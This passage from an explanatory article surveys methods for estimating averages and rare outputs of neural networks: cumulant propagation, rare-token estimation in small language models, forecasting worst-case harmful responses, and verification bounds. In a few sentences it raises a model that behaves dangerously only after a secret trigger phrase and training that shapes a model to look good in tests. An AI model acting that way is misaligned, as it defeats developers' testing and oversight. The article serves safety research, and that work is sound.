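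This argument doesn't apply to a unit's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so the algorithm calculates variances separately, without cutting off the sum. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one for odd K, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

Keeping third-order cumulants corrects for lopsided distributions, but a layer of width n has n³ of them, or about 17 million at width 256. In general, keeping cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K and takes computation proportional to n^(K+1). For K ≥ 3, a compressed representation can make the computation proportional to n^K instead.

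### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the compressed version reaches a mean squared error of about ε² with work proportional to n/ε², provided ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling needs work proportional to n²/ε², so the compressed version's advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions, and it averages over random weights.

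They then tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights, with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To get the true averages, they ran each network on 2^34, or about 17 billion, random inputs. The table compares the best versions with sampling at width 256, using the same number of operations:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
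| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

Replacing ReLU with two other common activation functions gave similar results. Spreading the sample points more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last nonlinear function to output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average became a probability. Using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm estimated probabilities around 1.8 × 10^−6 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs for that accuracy. The algorithm did better than all the alternatives the researchers tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, it was hardly better than guessing zero.

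A developer can also use the estimates to train a network, by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated average error. This could teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training examples. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel out, while the errors of a mechanistic estimate are systematic.

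Depth is the method's main weakness. Its error appears to grow as the number of layers to the power K, so doubling the depth makes the error eight times larger when K = 3, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The method also struggles with narrow networks, where a higher K can make the estimate worse. The comparisons count operations rather than running time. On actual processors the method lost much of its advantage, partly because its slowest steps ran in unoptimized code.

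The center has since invited others to improve on these algorithms, offering prizes of at least $100,000 in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, allows any method, including sampling. The networks are 256 wide and have 32 layers, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. If the error does grow as the depth to the power K, then with K = 3 it would be about 500 times larger for these networks than for a four-layer network, so the contest tests the algorithms on deep networks, where they are weakest.

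### Products of random functions

The average-case principle also covers problems that don't look like neural networks. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with averages over x of a product F(c₁, x) × ... × F(c_k, x), where the c's are random. If each factor is 1 when x satisfies one random clause and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of variable assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. If each factor instead tests whether x lies on one side of a random plane, the average is the chance that every output of a random one-layer ReLU network is positive.

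The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. The exact product would soon have too many terms, so after each step the algorithm replaces it with a simpler function. It can choose a good approximation because the distribution of the remaining factors is known in advance. For random planes, it keeps a low-degree polynomial.

For the plane and 3-SAT problems, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It does worse than sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. These problems show that the approach isn't specific to MLPs, but they provide little evidence about trained networks because they have a lot of symmetry and no learned weights.

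### Rare outputs of small language models

Estimating the probability of rare events in trained language models has so far required running the models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, using tokens for which this probability was between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They gave each estimation method as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

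"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution, it counts as a thousandth of a case. Activation extrapolation records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme ones would occur. The better version of this method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

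Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives each hash a probability of about 2^−256.

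The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate.

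Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the token, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, an event of probability 10^−9 takes nine rounds to reach. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the method beats recombination on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombination wins because it tends to overestimate.

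All these results concern a single token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole responses. The method steers the model toward harmful behavior to produce examples, then corrects for the steering.

### Extrapolating to the worst of many requests

A developer may care less about the average request than about the worst one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that companies test models on hundreds or thousands of requests but deploy them to answer billions a day. For each test request, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful response. One forward pass gives the probability of a specified text, so they could measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling answers.

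Let p be the highest chance of a given harmful response to any one of n requests. Researchers found that −log p usually shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If p is 10^−8 for 100 requests and 10^−4 for 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 requests and 10^−1 for 100,000. A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 requests would then have a 10% chance of giving that response to the worst of 100,000.

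To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest-risk test requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. In their tests, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

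The forecasts assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source. They also assume that the trend continues, so they would not count as "mechanistic" under the center's definition. If a model behaved dangerously only after a secret phrase, a thousand requests without the phrase would not reveal the behavior.

### Bounds that hold for every input

Other methods don't use probabilities and instead try to prove that an output always stays within a certain range. The simplest, interval propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. In the small network above, suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Then z₁ lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.4. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y = 3h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between −1 and 4.2.

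This takes only about twice as much work as a forward pass, and the limits are certain to hold. But the upper limit is too high to confirm that y stays below 4, even though y never exceeds 3.2. The calculation combines h₁ = 1.4 with h₂ = 0, although h₁ reaches 1.4 only when x₁ = 1, which makes h₂ equal to 1. In deep networks, such errors build up from layer to layer and may make the limits useless.

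Finding the exact limits can be very hard. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations to consider. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network break a given rule is NP-complete, and so as hard as satisfiability. This is because a network can encode a logical formula. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0) is 1 when the clause "a or b or c" is true and 0 when it is false. The sum of these values can equal the number of clauses only if some setting satisfies them all. A few more ReLUs can penalize inputs between 0 and 1.

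So unless P = NP, no method can answer such questions exactly in polynomial time for every network. Particular networks can be easier, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. By 2024, the best programs could prove claims about some image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to one picture can't change its label. Large language models have thousands of times more weights, and "harmful" is much harder to express as a formula.

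The hardness result doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, a random setting satisfies it with probability 2^−100. Estimating this probability as zero is as good as sampling with fewer than about 2^100 runs, so a method can satisfy the principle without finding the solution.

### From random to trained networks

Training can break the assumptions behind cumulant propagation. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the useful information. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network. The algorithm would then need advice about which cumulants to track. The center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update the advice each time training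 changes the weights.

In 2025, the center was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The advice for these networks is a list of coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The center believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training, but it had not yet found an efficient way to calculate the average from them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by one of the center's researchers, says the center doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem in which advice has to supply the structure.

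The results above also require a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for the messages people send to a chatbot. The center's researchers suggest learning the distribution from samples and then analyzing the network mechanistically. They argue that it is safer to generalize from samples of the data than from samples of the model's behavior, because training might have shaped the model to look good in tests.

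### Would irreducible structure defeat the principle?

If Wolfram is right that training keeps whatever computation happens to work, a trained network's average behavior may have no simple explanation. The center doesn't expect one. Its advice can be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided an algorithm can use it.

The principle also allows for facts that have no explanation. In one of the center's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50%. Only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given the advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. This takes no more computation than the principle allows, because sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference.

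Irreducibility in single runs doesn't make an average hard to estimate. Rule 30 and the pseudorandom functions in TC0, discussed earlier, both have averages that are easy to predict. A counterexample would be a network whose average is far from what any analysis predicts, with no explanation short enough to fit in the permitted advice. The center believes that such coincidences don't happen. This fits the experience of mathematicians and physicists but is unproved.

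Hidden structure is a more serious problem. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in practice beyond what running it would. If someone did this to a network's weights, analyzing them would be hopeless. The center proposes following the training and recording structure as it forms. This might work for the company that trains a model, but not for someone who has only the finished weights.

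Even the company would need a practical way to find the advice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the center's executive director, describes two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior was. He puts the chance that the center achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.
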